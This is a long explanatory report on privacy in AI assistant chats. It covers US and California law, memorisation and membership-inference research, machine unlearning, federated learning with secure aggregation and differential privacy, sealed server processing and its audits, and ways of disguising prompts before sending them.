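The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates privacy through its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can generally collect what data it likes if it is honest about doing so, but it breaks the law if it promises not to train on chats and then does. The remedies can be severe. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million for keeping children's Alexa voice recordings.

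California gives people rights closer to European ones. They can see, correct and delete their data, stop a company from selling or sharing it, and limit some uses of sensitive data. The table compares how the two laws would apply to the note about sertraline.

| The woman wants to | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| See what the operator has inferred about her | Yes | Yes |
| Delete an inference | Usually | Unclear; the right covers data collected from her |
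| Prevent storage of health data without her agreement | Operator needs explicit consent or another exception | No general right; she can limit some uses |
| Stop the operator using her chats for its own ads | Yes | Only partly; the opt-out covers sale and sharing |

Loomba and Leong note that California treats inferences used for profiling as personal information, so what an assistant infers about a user can be regulated like what she typed. The right to opt out of the sale or sharing of data is less useful against an assistant, because all five operators that Christakis studied promise not to sell users' data, and an operator can choose ads from its own records without selling or sharing anything. Since August 2026, Californians have also been able to make all registered data brokers delete their data with a single request. This covers companies that might know about the woman's visits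 to a solicitor, but it doesn't cover the assistant she chose to talk to.

Lawmakers have focused mostly on chatbot safety. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* finds that dozens of state bills deal with chatbots but few contain privacy rules. A model bill from the Consumer Federation of America would address ads based on inferences, users' access to their logs, and unrequested judgements about users' personalities. Zweifel-Keegan points out that rules covering only users' messages and the chatbot's replies would miss the hidden steps in between, where the software retrieves stored facts and may log them again.

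In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their companion chatbots work and what they do with personal information from conversations. Federal inquiries continued in 2026, and in June a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a wide-ranging subpoena about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Euronews' *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (2026). These inquiries may lead to settlements with real limits on data use, but they are not evidence that a company broke the law.

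### Consent, inferences and proof

European law relies heavily on consent, and people give it carelessly. An assistant that followed every rule might ask a user separately about memory, health data, personalised ads and combining services. By the fourth request, the user would probably click whatever dismissed it. The click would also be a poor guide to what the user wants. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. In another survey, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical topics with a chatbot. Both findings make sense if people want medical advice without having their health information stored, but a single "agree" button does not offer that choice.

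The rights to see, correct and delete data work well for a stored note, but less well for an inference that is never stored. A model can work out from a user's log that they are depressed, use that conclusion in one answer or one ad, and store nothing. The GDPR applies to this processing too, but afterwards the user has no record of the inference to request. Deleting the log would remove the evidence for future guesses, but the user would lose their whole history.

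Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company keeps its promises. Christakis describes the protections in consumer chatbots as "overwhelmingly promise-based", meaning that users must trust policies and settings that the company can revise. Regulators can demand internal documents, but few have the staff to test every assistant, and the companies change their systems often.

In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act, which cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026). The stricter rules require yearly independent audits, a public archive of ads and access to data for approved researchers. The audits test compliance with that Act, not the GDPR, but the archive would at least let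 researchers see what advertisers are running.

Defenders of the GDPR can fairly say that much of what the public knows about these systems comes from access rights. The people who donated their ChatGPT memories to researchers could do so because OpenAI lets users download their data, probably in part because laws require access. Many of the donors lived in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, so a tool that helps a company comply in Europe can also help people elsewhere. Uber drivers have also used access requests to defend their employment rights (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*).

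Access to that evidence is less secure than it was. By September 2026, the file ChatGPT users could download no longer appeared to include individual memories. Europeans can still formally request everything OpenAI holds about them, and they currently do not have to say why. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus would let companies refuse requests they consider abusive because the person has a purpose other than protecting their data. A company might try to use that exception to refuse a request from someone who wanted to give the file to a researcher.

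## Training on personal data without pooling or memorising it

If OpenAI trains a model on the woman's February chat, as its default settings allow, the model may later repeat some of her words to a stranger, even if she has deleted the chat by then. Engineers therefore try to prevent this before or during training. They can leave people's text on their phones and collect only the model adjustments calculated from it, combine those adjustments so that only the total is visible, or limit how much any one person's text can change the model. Google has used all three in its phone keyboard, Gboard.

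### How much models memorise

Researchers usually test for memorisation by trying to extract training text from a model. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common procedure. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50. Anyone who tried this on the woman's chat would already need to know the first 50 tokens of her message, or roughly 40 words.

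Output that matches training text does not always prove that the model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that ChatGPT will repeat a passage that was not in its training data if a user pastes it in and asks for it back. A model can also complete a stock phrase by predicting well. A careful tester therefore runs the same procedure on similar text from outside the training data and looks for a clear difference in the results.

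*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and notes that a model is more likely to memorise text that occurs many times. According to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), large production models can reproduce training examples almost word for word in response to suitable prompts.

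Most of these tests measure how much training data an attacker can extract from a model. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also measured how much models reproduce without an attack. They used three models whose makers had published all the training data, so they could check every output against it. When they prompted the models with the openings of training documents, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were exact copies at least 50 tokens long. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most three of every 10,000 were. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did under attack, but most of it was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

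The attacks extracted 0.2% to 0.9% of the passages that appeared only once in the models' training data, and in most cases far more of those that appeared at least ten times. This is fairly good news for the woman, because she asked about sertraline and wine once, in her own words. If the landlord sent the same text to 50 tenants and many of them pasted it into ChatGPT, the model might learn the standard paragraphs, though probably not her name or her rent, which would differ from letter to letter. Someone who pastes the same CV into 40 conversations is at greater risk.

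The results may not apply directly to a commercial assistant, because the three models were trained on public text rather than private chats and had not been trained further to become chatbots.

Membership inference is a less demanding attack that tries to establish only whether a particular text was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on the records of its HIV patients, for example, proving that a man's record was among them would reveal his diagnosis. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attacks and finds that they do no better than guessing on the enormous collections used for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Some earlier studies reported success, but they compared training text with newer text from outside the training data, so their methods may only have detected how old the text was.

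The attacks work much better on data used for fine-tuning, the later stage in which a company adapts a model with a smaller set of examples, because this stage often repeats each example several times. They also work better when the attacker has many texts from the same source, so a year of one person's chats might be easier to detect than a single message.

### Whether memorisation gets too much attention

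Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers worry too much about memorisation. They collected 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and had a language model sort them by the kind of incident they addressed. Of these papers, 48.4% concerned leaks of training data. Another 43.6% concerned the exposure of users' chats, and most of those dealt with technical ways to avoid central collection. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring people's traits, 2.0% with leaks through assistants that use tools or outside documents, and 0.2% with gathering scattered facts about a person from the web.

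A count of papers is a rough measure of misplaced effort, because much of this research predates chatbots and problems with clean mathematical definitions attract more conference papers than problems like misleading settings pages. Still, the argument fits the public record well, since the warrants, lawsuits and breaches that have exposed people's conversations involved stored logs rather than text extracted from a model.

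Mireshghallah and Li dismiss the danger of memorisation in pre-training but consider it real in fine-tuning. They cite a study in which fine-tuning raised memorisation from 0–5% to 60–75%. Companies often use people's chats for fine-tuning, so the woman can take little comfort from what they say about pre-training unless she knows at which stage OpenAI would use her conversation. Operators generally do not disclose this.

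### Why one person's data is hard to remove

Training changes a model in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. If the woman's chat affects step 1,000 of a million, an engineer who recorded that adjustment could subtract it at the end, but this would not undo its slight effect on each of the 999,000 later steps. The reliable way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her chat. No operator will do that for each deletion request if training takes weeks on thousands of chips.

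Machine unlearning is the attempt to alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, "without the massive cost of retraining a model from scratch" (Ribero, 2026, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*). The obvious check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the data. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) made this comparison and found that an adversary could tell the two models apart, so the unlearning had left traces.

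An operator cannot use this check routinely, because it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, call reliable evaluation an open question. Newer statistical tests can show that a claim of unlearning is false. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tried one such test on a standard set of small images and on Shakespeare's text. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a better test might still show that the claim is false.

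The operator also has to know what to remove. If it unlinked the woman's chats from her account before training, it may no longer be able to find them. Her husband may have described the same separation in his own chats, which she has no right to delete. These difficulties make it much more attractive to limit what a model learns about her in the first place.

### Federated averaging

Researchers at Google introduced federated learning in 2016. The company has used it to suggest words and emoji on Android phones, and Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition. The basic method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

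1. A server sends the current model to a few thousand phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy for a short time on its owner's text.
3. Each phone subtracts the weights it received from its new weights and sends back the difference, called an update.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

In symbols, if w is the model's weights, Δₖ is the update from phone k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone and n is the total number in the round, then

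new w = old w + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + (n₂/n) × Δ₂ + … and so on for every phone

Suppose three phones have the same number of examples, and one of the model's weights is 0.500. The first phone would raise it by 0.003, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.004. The server averages these changes and raises the weight by 0.004, to 0.504. It does the same for every other weight. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes keyboard models with 2.4 million to 6.4 million weights. A phone takes part only under conditions such as being plugged in to charge and connected to an unmetered network, so training doesn't drain the battery or use up a data allowance.

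The server never receives the text, but an update can reveal a good deal about it. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), a paper from Apple, gives a simple case. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) from one person's data is

(prediction − outcome) × the person's data

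A model might predict whether someone will click on an advertisement from three facts: whether they take an antidepressant, own a car and rent their home. A woman's data might be (1, 0, 1). If the model gives her a 0.8 chance of clicking and she does not click, the gradient is 0.8 × (1, 0, 1), or (0.8, 0, 0.8). Anyone who sees the gradient can tell from it that she takes an antidepressant and rents but has no car.

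Language models are more complicated, but their updates can also reveal the training data. A keyboard model stores an input list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and in simple versions of training, a phone changes only the lists for words its owner has typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model, accurately recovered the words people had typed, and could put them in order to reconstruct whole sentences. Neither training on small batches of text nor adding noise on the phone prevented this in their tests. With federated learning alone, Google doesn't collect the messages but might still be able to work out their contents.

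### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the updates, so a phone can disguise its own update as long as the disguises cancel out. In the three-phone example, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Phones A and B agree on 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6. One phone in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Phone | True value | Masks | What the server sees |
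|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 7 + 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | − 2 − 6 | −4 |

The server adds 12, 4 and −4 and gets 12, which is also the sum of the true values 3, 5 and 4. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out. The server can't infer anything about A's true value from the 12 that A sent, because A would have sent the same number if its value had been 10 and its masks had added up to 2.

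With masks this small, the server could still rule out some values. Real systems choose masks at random from a large range and use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap around at 100, C sends 96 instead of −4, and the total of 112 becomes 12. Each masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the true value.

Phones also lose their connections. If C disconnects after the phones agree on their masks, the server has only 12 and 4. These add up to 16 instead of 8, the true total for A and B, because nothing cancels the masks they shared with C. The remaining phones must help the server remove those masks, which takes more rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that having to keep phones online for several rounds limited how widely Google could use the method.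 Their newer protocol lets each phone submit its data in a single message, while small groups of phones hold the information needed to unlock the total. Google is using it for statistics about Android's safety features.

Xu and colleagues found that secure aggregation made training notably slower for the keyboard too. They used it for only two of their 2023 models, US English and Spanish as used in Spain.

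A total can reveal one person's data even if the protocol works perfectly. If the server already knows the values from A and B, it can subtract them from 12 to find C's. A dishonest operator could arrange this by filling the rest of a round with fake phones whose values it knows. Even in a round of 6,500 real phones, if only the woman has typed "sertraline", much of the total for that word comes from her, so her contribution is still visible even though the total doesn't show who sent it.

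### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with rare contributions by adding randomness, so that nobody can be sure whether a particular person's data affected the result. The definition compares two versions of the data that differ only in one person's contribution. For every possible set of results S,

P(result in S with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without her data) + δ

The same must hold with the two versions swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If ε is 0, her data make no difference, so the method can't learn anything from her. Larger values allow more accuracy but give less privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, often around one in ten billion.

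Randomised response, a survey technique, shows how this works. A researcher wants to know how many people take an antidepressant. Each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4, and nobody else knows which they gave. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who takes an antidepressant (3/4) as from someone who doesn't (1/4), so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

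Suppose 40% of people say "yes". If p is the true share,

0.40 = (3/4) × p + (1/4) × (1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

so p is 0.30, or 30%. The researcher learns the rate for the group, but a single "yes" remains weak evidence. Of every 40 people who say it, 22 or 23 take an antidepressant and the rest do not.

This kind of privacy makes the results less accurate. With 1,000 people, the false answers alone would typically throw off the estimated number of antidepressant users by about 27. If everyone instead told the truth to a trusted researcher, who then added noise once to the final count, the same ε would require an error of only one or two people. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) also notes that adding noise on each device reduces accuracy more than adding it after the data have been combined. However, people then have to trust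 whoever adds the noise to the combined data.

### Clipping and noise in training

Training a model involves adding up long lists of numbers, and one person could in principle send an enormous update. Engineers first limit the size of each update, which is called clipping. If ‖Δ‖ is the length of a person's update and C is the greatest length allowed, the phone sends

Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

The phone sends an update shorter than C unchanged. If C is 5 and an update has length 20, the phone divides every number in it by four. The server then adds random noise to each weight in the total, with a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.

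For British English, Xu and colleagues chose a clipping length of 5 and a noise multiplier of 7, with at least 6,500 phones in each round. The noise has a standard deviation of 35 (5 × 7), while one phone can change the total by at most 5, so the noise hides a phrase that only one person types. But if 6,500 phones each raise the same weight by 0.1, the total rises by 650, which is far larger than the noise, so the model can still learn how people generally write.

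Each training round a phone joins reveals a little more about its user's data, so the privacy loss builds up. Google limits this loss by making phones wait two to six days between contributions. It also correlates the noise added in successive rounds so that less of it accumulates in the finished model.

### What Google's keyboard gave up

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google released its first keyboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee in February 2022. By 2023, Google had trained more than 20 such models. For those that re-rank candidate words as a person types, ε ranged from 5.13 in Russian to 9.56 in European Portuguese. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports ε values of 4.84 for English and 11.58 for Mexican Spanish in later releases.

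Private training seems to have made the keyboard's suggestions almost no worse for users. In live tests of next-word prediction in US English, the private model was 0.11% more accurate than an ordinary neural network, but people picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. In Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private models did slightly better on both measures. The comparison may understate any loss in quality, because Google gave the private models an advantage by training them on public web pages first.

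The privacy guarantees vary more than the accuracy does. With an ε of 4.84, seeing the model could multiply an attacker's odds that a particular phone took part by up to e^4.84, or about 126, so odds of 1 to 9,999 could rise to about 1 to 79. With an ε of 11.58, the factor is about 107,000, and the same odds could rise to nearly 11 to 1. These are worst cases, in which the attacker knows almost everything except whether that phone took part, and a real attacker would probably learn far less. Even so, a company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε tells users very little about how strong the guarantee is.

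Google's newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), improves on these figures. Google used it to train an English keyboard model that matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions, in a test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model's privacy loss was a third of the older model's on a related measure. That is an ε of roughly 4 instead of 7.5, judging by models for which Google has published both measures. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

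It achieved this by moving the data to Google's servers. Phones now encrypt their training text and upload it instead of computing updates themselves, and protected hardware on the servers should decrypt it only for programs that Google has published in advance. The server can then schedule contributions so that they waste as little of the privacy limit as possible. The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system had used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days, and had favoured those that were often charging. The new one collected 17.8 million contributions in about six days and used them all.

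This stretches the meaning of "federated". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) summarised the technique as learning "without exchanging" local data, but also proposed a newer definition based on who controls the data instead of where they are. The 2026 system meets the newer definition. Users who chose Gboard because their words never left their phones might disagree, and their protection now depends on the hardware as well as the mathematics.

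### Larger language models

The new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, far fewer than an AI assistant has. The largest private models come from ordinary central training with clipping and noise. Google used this method for all of the training of *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights and an ε of at most 2. Google tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without the protection showed some.

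The cost was much higher than on the keyboard. The table gives scores in per cent on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 (2019), not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the announcement of the model, puts it about five years behind models trained without privacy protection. Part of that gap comes from using the design and training data of Gemma 2 instead of the newer Gemma 3, not from the privacy protection. The heavy loss on trivia makes sense, though, because the training method handles a fact that occurs in only a few documents much like a private detail about one person.

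*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, which is that private training can leave a model making more false claims about new topics. The researchers fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on AI topics that were new to it. Without privacy, 37.7% of its factual claims were correct. This fell to 33.8% with an ε of 16 and to 31.6% with an ε of 8, which was slightly below the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning. The model trained with an ε of 8 had apparently learned almost nothing reliable about the new topics, but it wrote about them anyway. On science topics, where it had some background, the loss was only about 2.5 percentage points. The noise did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

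An operator could train a model on public text normally, then use differential privacy when fine-tuning it on chats. The model would learn common preferences, such as how people like a lease explained, without losing much of its general knowledge. Differential privacy would not protect the public text, so it would not help someone whose address was on a web page.

A value of ε also means little unless readers know how much data it covers. For the keyboard, it covers everything from one device. For VaultGemma, it covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 700 or 800 words, and two copies of the same document count separately. If the woman mentioned her separation in ten sequences, the ε for all ten together could be as high as 20, which is no practical protection. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that where data belong to identifiable users, it would be better to protect each user as a whole.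 Chat logs are that kind of data, and heavy users would be the hardest to protect because the operator would have to clip their contributions most.

Differential privacy is easier to apply to statistics than to a large model. To learn how people use its Recorder app, Google uses a language model running in protected hardware to sort transcripts into categories such as reminders and business meetings. Its analysts see only the counts, with noise added. Slides from a June 2026 USENIX conference give an ε of 1 for each user. The noise also limits what attackers can learn by starting from known facts about a person, the method researchers used to attack a copy of Anthropic's Clio.

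### What the coordinator still decides

Leaving the data on people's phones does not give those people control over how the data are used. For its keyboard, Google chooses the model, writes the software on the phone and the server, and sets ε. It also chooses the objective, meaning what the training rewards. Phone owners can opt out of training but have no say in its purpose. The same federated system that learns to predict a person's next word could learn to predict which advertisement they will click, with the same ε and the same secure totals.

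Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* acknowledges that users of the older system had no way to inspect how the company combined their data. With considerable effort, an expert could examine the program on the phone, but not the one on the server. The 2026 system publishes its server programs in a public log, so outsiders can confirm that the programs add the promised noise. Google may still load some of its own processing steps privately, as long as they work on one user's data at a time and leave the privacy guarantee intact.

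These methods also don't stop a model from drawing conclusions about people. Differential privacy limits what a model learns about the woman from her own data. But even a model that was never trained on her data can learn from other people's that those who ask about sertraline are often depressed, and apply this to her when she asks. The models that guessed people's countries and genders from their ChatGPT histories did not need earlier data about them.

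Her conversations are exposed simply because she has to send her questions to the assistant's operator to get an answer, whereas a keyboard model can run on the phone. If OpenAI fine-tuned its next model on her chats with an ε of 1, that model would be very unlikely to repeat what she wrote about her divorce. But the September conversation would still be in her chat history, and the company could read it or hand it to a court.

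## Running an assistant so that its operator cannot read the conversation

Encryption protects the woman's question about sertraline on its way to OpenAI, but the company's servers have to decrypt it before the model can answer. *PromptPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) describes this as a basic risk of AI assistants, because an ordinary model "must receive the user's prompt in the clear". Engineers can instead run the model on her own device, or on a server inside hardware that the operator cannot see into. They can also try to compute on data that stay encrypted, or change the prompt before it leaves her phone.

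### Running the model on a phone or laptop

If the model runs on the woman's phone, her question never has to leave it. The main obstacle is memory, because the device has to hold all of the model's weights. Llama 3.3, the downloadable model that Zaman and Garimella used, has 70 billion weights. Even if an engineer compresses each one to half a byte, they take up

70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 gigabytes

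Most recent phones have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything they do, which is too little for Llama 3.3, so running it would take an expensive laptop. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes and fits on a good phone, but it is less accurate on factual questions and worse at reasoning.

Apple's Core AI software lets developers convert an existing model to run on Apple hardware, as Willison describes. But according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software on the user's behalf, go to servers.

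A local assistant also contacts other computers when it searches the web. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied assistants that run on the user's machine and read many websites to answer one question. An internet provider can't read the encrypted pages, but it can usually see which sites a device contacts and when. The assistants visited 70 to 140 sites per question in a rapid burst, which makes their traffic easy to pick out. For the woman's question, the list might include a drug database, an alcohol charity and a forum about depression.

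To test what such a list reveals, the researchers ran sample questions through the assistants, recorded the sites they visited, and trained a language model to guess each question from those sites. The guesses recovered more than 73% of what the questions were about and what they asked for, by the researchers' own measure of similarity, though not their exact wording. Over several sessions, the model also inferred up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users. The attack still worked when the observer missed 40% of the visits.

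Jeong and colleagues reduced the attack's success by 29% on average, with almost no loss in answer quality, by adding decoy searches or steering the assistant towards general-purpose sites. They assumed that the user had no virtual private network (VPN), which would hide the list of sites from the internet provider but show it to the VPN company. With an ordinary cloud assistant, the operator's servers visit the sites, so the woman's internet provider learns only that she uses ChatGPT. Running the assistant locally would therefore reveal more about her searches to her internet provider, but the landlord's letter and a year of her chats would stay on her own device, which is a good trade-off for most people.

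### How sealed processing works

Sealed processing allows a model that is too large for a phone to run on the operator's server. The server's processor encrypts the memory the model uses and keeps out the machine's own operating system and its administrators. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes the steps:

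1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs the genuine WhatsApp app but not whose phone it is.
2. It asks for a connection through Fastly, an outside company that removes the phone's internet address. Meta's system then picks a server without knowing who is asking, so a dishonest employee can't steer one person's questions to a tampered machine.
3. The server sends an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running, and the phone checks it.
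4. If the check succeeds, the phone and the protected software agree on a temporary key, and the phone uses it to encrypt the question.
5. The protected software decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer and discards both.

When the server starts, its processor hashes the software into a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. For the attestation, the processor signs this fingerprint with a key unique to that chip, which the manufacturer, AMD, vouches for. The attestation also includes a random number that the phone has just chosen, so the server cannot reuse an old attestation. The phone then sends nothing unless it finds proof that the fingerprint is in a log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company.

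A fingerprint proves which program is running but not what the program does with messages, so somebody has to read its code. Meta promises to give researchers the programs listed in the log. To copy the woman's messages, Meta would have to log a version that does so, which a researcher could later find. But Meta keeps the language models and their standing instructions private. Outsiders can confirm that every user gets a logged version of them, but they can't inspect how the models are instructed to treat people.

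The protected software also keeps nothing between requests, so a thief who later stole the server would find no conversation history on it. If the woman asks about wine and then about beer, her phone has to send the first question and its answer again with the second question.

Meta allows an exception to the anonymity. After its system picks a server, some features send the encrypted messages directly through Meta's network, so the company may see the user's internet address. Meta could then tell that someone at that address was using the feature, but not what they wrote.

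### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced this kind of system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 on servers with its own chips. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple began extending it to Google's data centres in June 2026, while still running its own servers. Where a compromised component could leak people's data, Apple requires attestations that rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so that one dishonest supplier could not make a phone accept a false one. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

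Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. TechInformed reports that its first uses were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries in the Recorder app. At launch, Google published the fingerprints of its server programs, but its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) left outside inspection of attestations for a later version.

Meta first used Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and help people write them. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for whole conversations with Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that nobody else can read the conversations, that the company does not save them, and that messages disappear by default. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) adds that the mode handles only text and that its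 web searches are not linked to the user's identity.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Requests too demanding for the device | Phone suggestions, recording summaries | Message summaries, writing help, Incognito Chat |
| Hardware | Apple's chips; in Google's data centres, chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google | AMD's and Google's chips | AMD's and Nvidia's chips |
| What outsiders can inspect | All server programs | At launch, only the programs' fingerprints | Programs, but not models or standing instructions |

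Christakis calls Meta's Incognito Chat the first mass-market case of confidentiality "enforced by design rather than by promise", although Apple had already used the same basic design for two years. Meta extended it to open-ended chatbot conversations, where people describe their illnesses and marriages.

People have to choose the mode, however, and in most countries Meta can still use ordinary conversations with Meta AI to select advertisements. Companies can also withdraw optional protections. Five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages, saying that very few people had turned it on.

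### What the auditors found

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine its system, and ten consultants spent a combined 100 working days on the review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that data could still leak if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to expose it. A user's phone trusts a key that Google's central systems control instead of checking the full attestation itself, and those systems could approve a modified server. The auditors consider some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model.

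Sealed processing stops a curious employee from reading a user's chat, but it offers less protection against a government, because a court might order the company to change its software. Apple's and Meta's public records would make such a change harder to hide but would not prevent it, since Apple alone decides which software its devices trust.

Meta's auditors found more serious problems before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used those settings to add a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation. In another, an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have reused its attestation indefinitely to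 impersonate the service. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

In a separate review of the summary service, NCC Group (2025) examined the source code and the settings of the protected machines. Christakis and Swire report that it confirmed the service kept no messages, but warned that users would lose their anonymity if Meta and the relay company worked together. These audits are much better evidence than a privacy policy. They also show that a small mistake can defeat the whole design without any phone detecting it, and no audit can show that it found every mistake.

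Some weaknesses are in the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly broken into protected processors by attaching equipment to a server's memory. AMD also does not promise to stop every side-channel attack, which infers data from indirect signs such as patterns of memory use. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia chips it uses do not encrypt their own memory or the links between them, but argues that these connections are too fast to tap easily and that nobody sells equipment for doing so. Physical attacks usually require access to the building, which makes them much less of a concern with strangers than with the operator.

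An eavesdropper may also learn something from encrypted traffic without breaking the encryption. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system did not pad messages to a standard length, so the size of an encrypted message revealed the length of the original. Timing can also be informative, for instance if a phone requests a summary whenever an email arrives. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the timing and length of a chatbot's replies revealed the rough topic. These leaks reveal far less than the text itself, and padding would reduce them but require sending more data.

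### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the server would never decrypt the question, so users would not have to trust its hardware. In a toy version, the phone encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret key, 7, so it sends 3 and 5 as 21 and 35.

Addition: 21 + 35 = 56, and the phone divides by 7 to get 8

Multiplication: 21 × 35 = 735, and the phone divides by 7 × 7 to get 15

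Both answers are right, although the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 15 never appeared on the server. A language model mostly adds and multiplies numbers, so a server could in principle run the whole model this way. But anyone could break this toy cipher. Practical versions mix random noise into each number. The noise grows with every multiplication, and the server has to do a lot of extra computation to keep it from corrupting the answer.

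In November 2025, Anderson and colleagues judged that the best methods of computing on encrypted data were still too slow for AI "by many orders of magnitude". These methods could handle small jobs such as producing a digital signature, but a modern model's answer requires millions to billions of times as much computation. If encryption made a model a million times slower, a five-second answer would take about 58 days. They also found it infeasible to split an AI model's work among several companies so that the companies could see the question only if enough of them conspired.

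### Changing the prompt before sending it

A user can protect herself without the operator's help by sending a different question. Dash and colleagues trained models to remove unnecessary personal details from questions. Yang and Iqbal went further and compared four ways of disguising the details that remain, using a model on the user's own device. The woman's question could become any of these:

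| Method | What the operator might receive |
|---|---|
| Redaction | Can I drink wine while taking [removed]? |
| Abstraction | Can I drink alcohol while taking an antidepressant? |
| Replacement | Can I drink wine while taking ibuprofen? |
| Noise | Can I drink wine while taking sertraline, ibuprofen or an antihistamine? |

Redaction makes her question unanswerable, and replacement could produce dangerous advice. Abstraction gets a reasonable answer but still suggests that she is depressed. With noise, she gets the full answer about sertraline, and software on her device deletes the parts about the other drugs.

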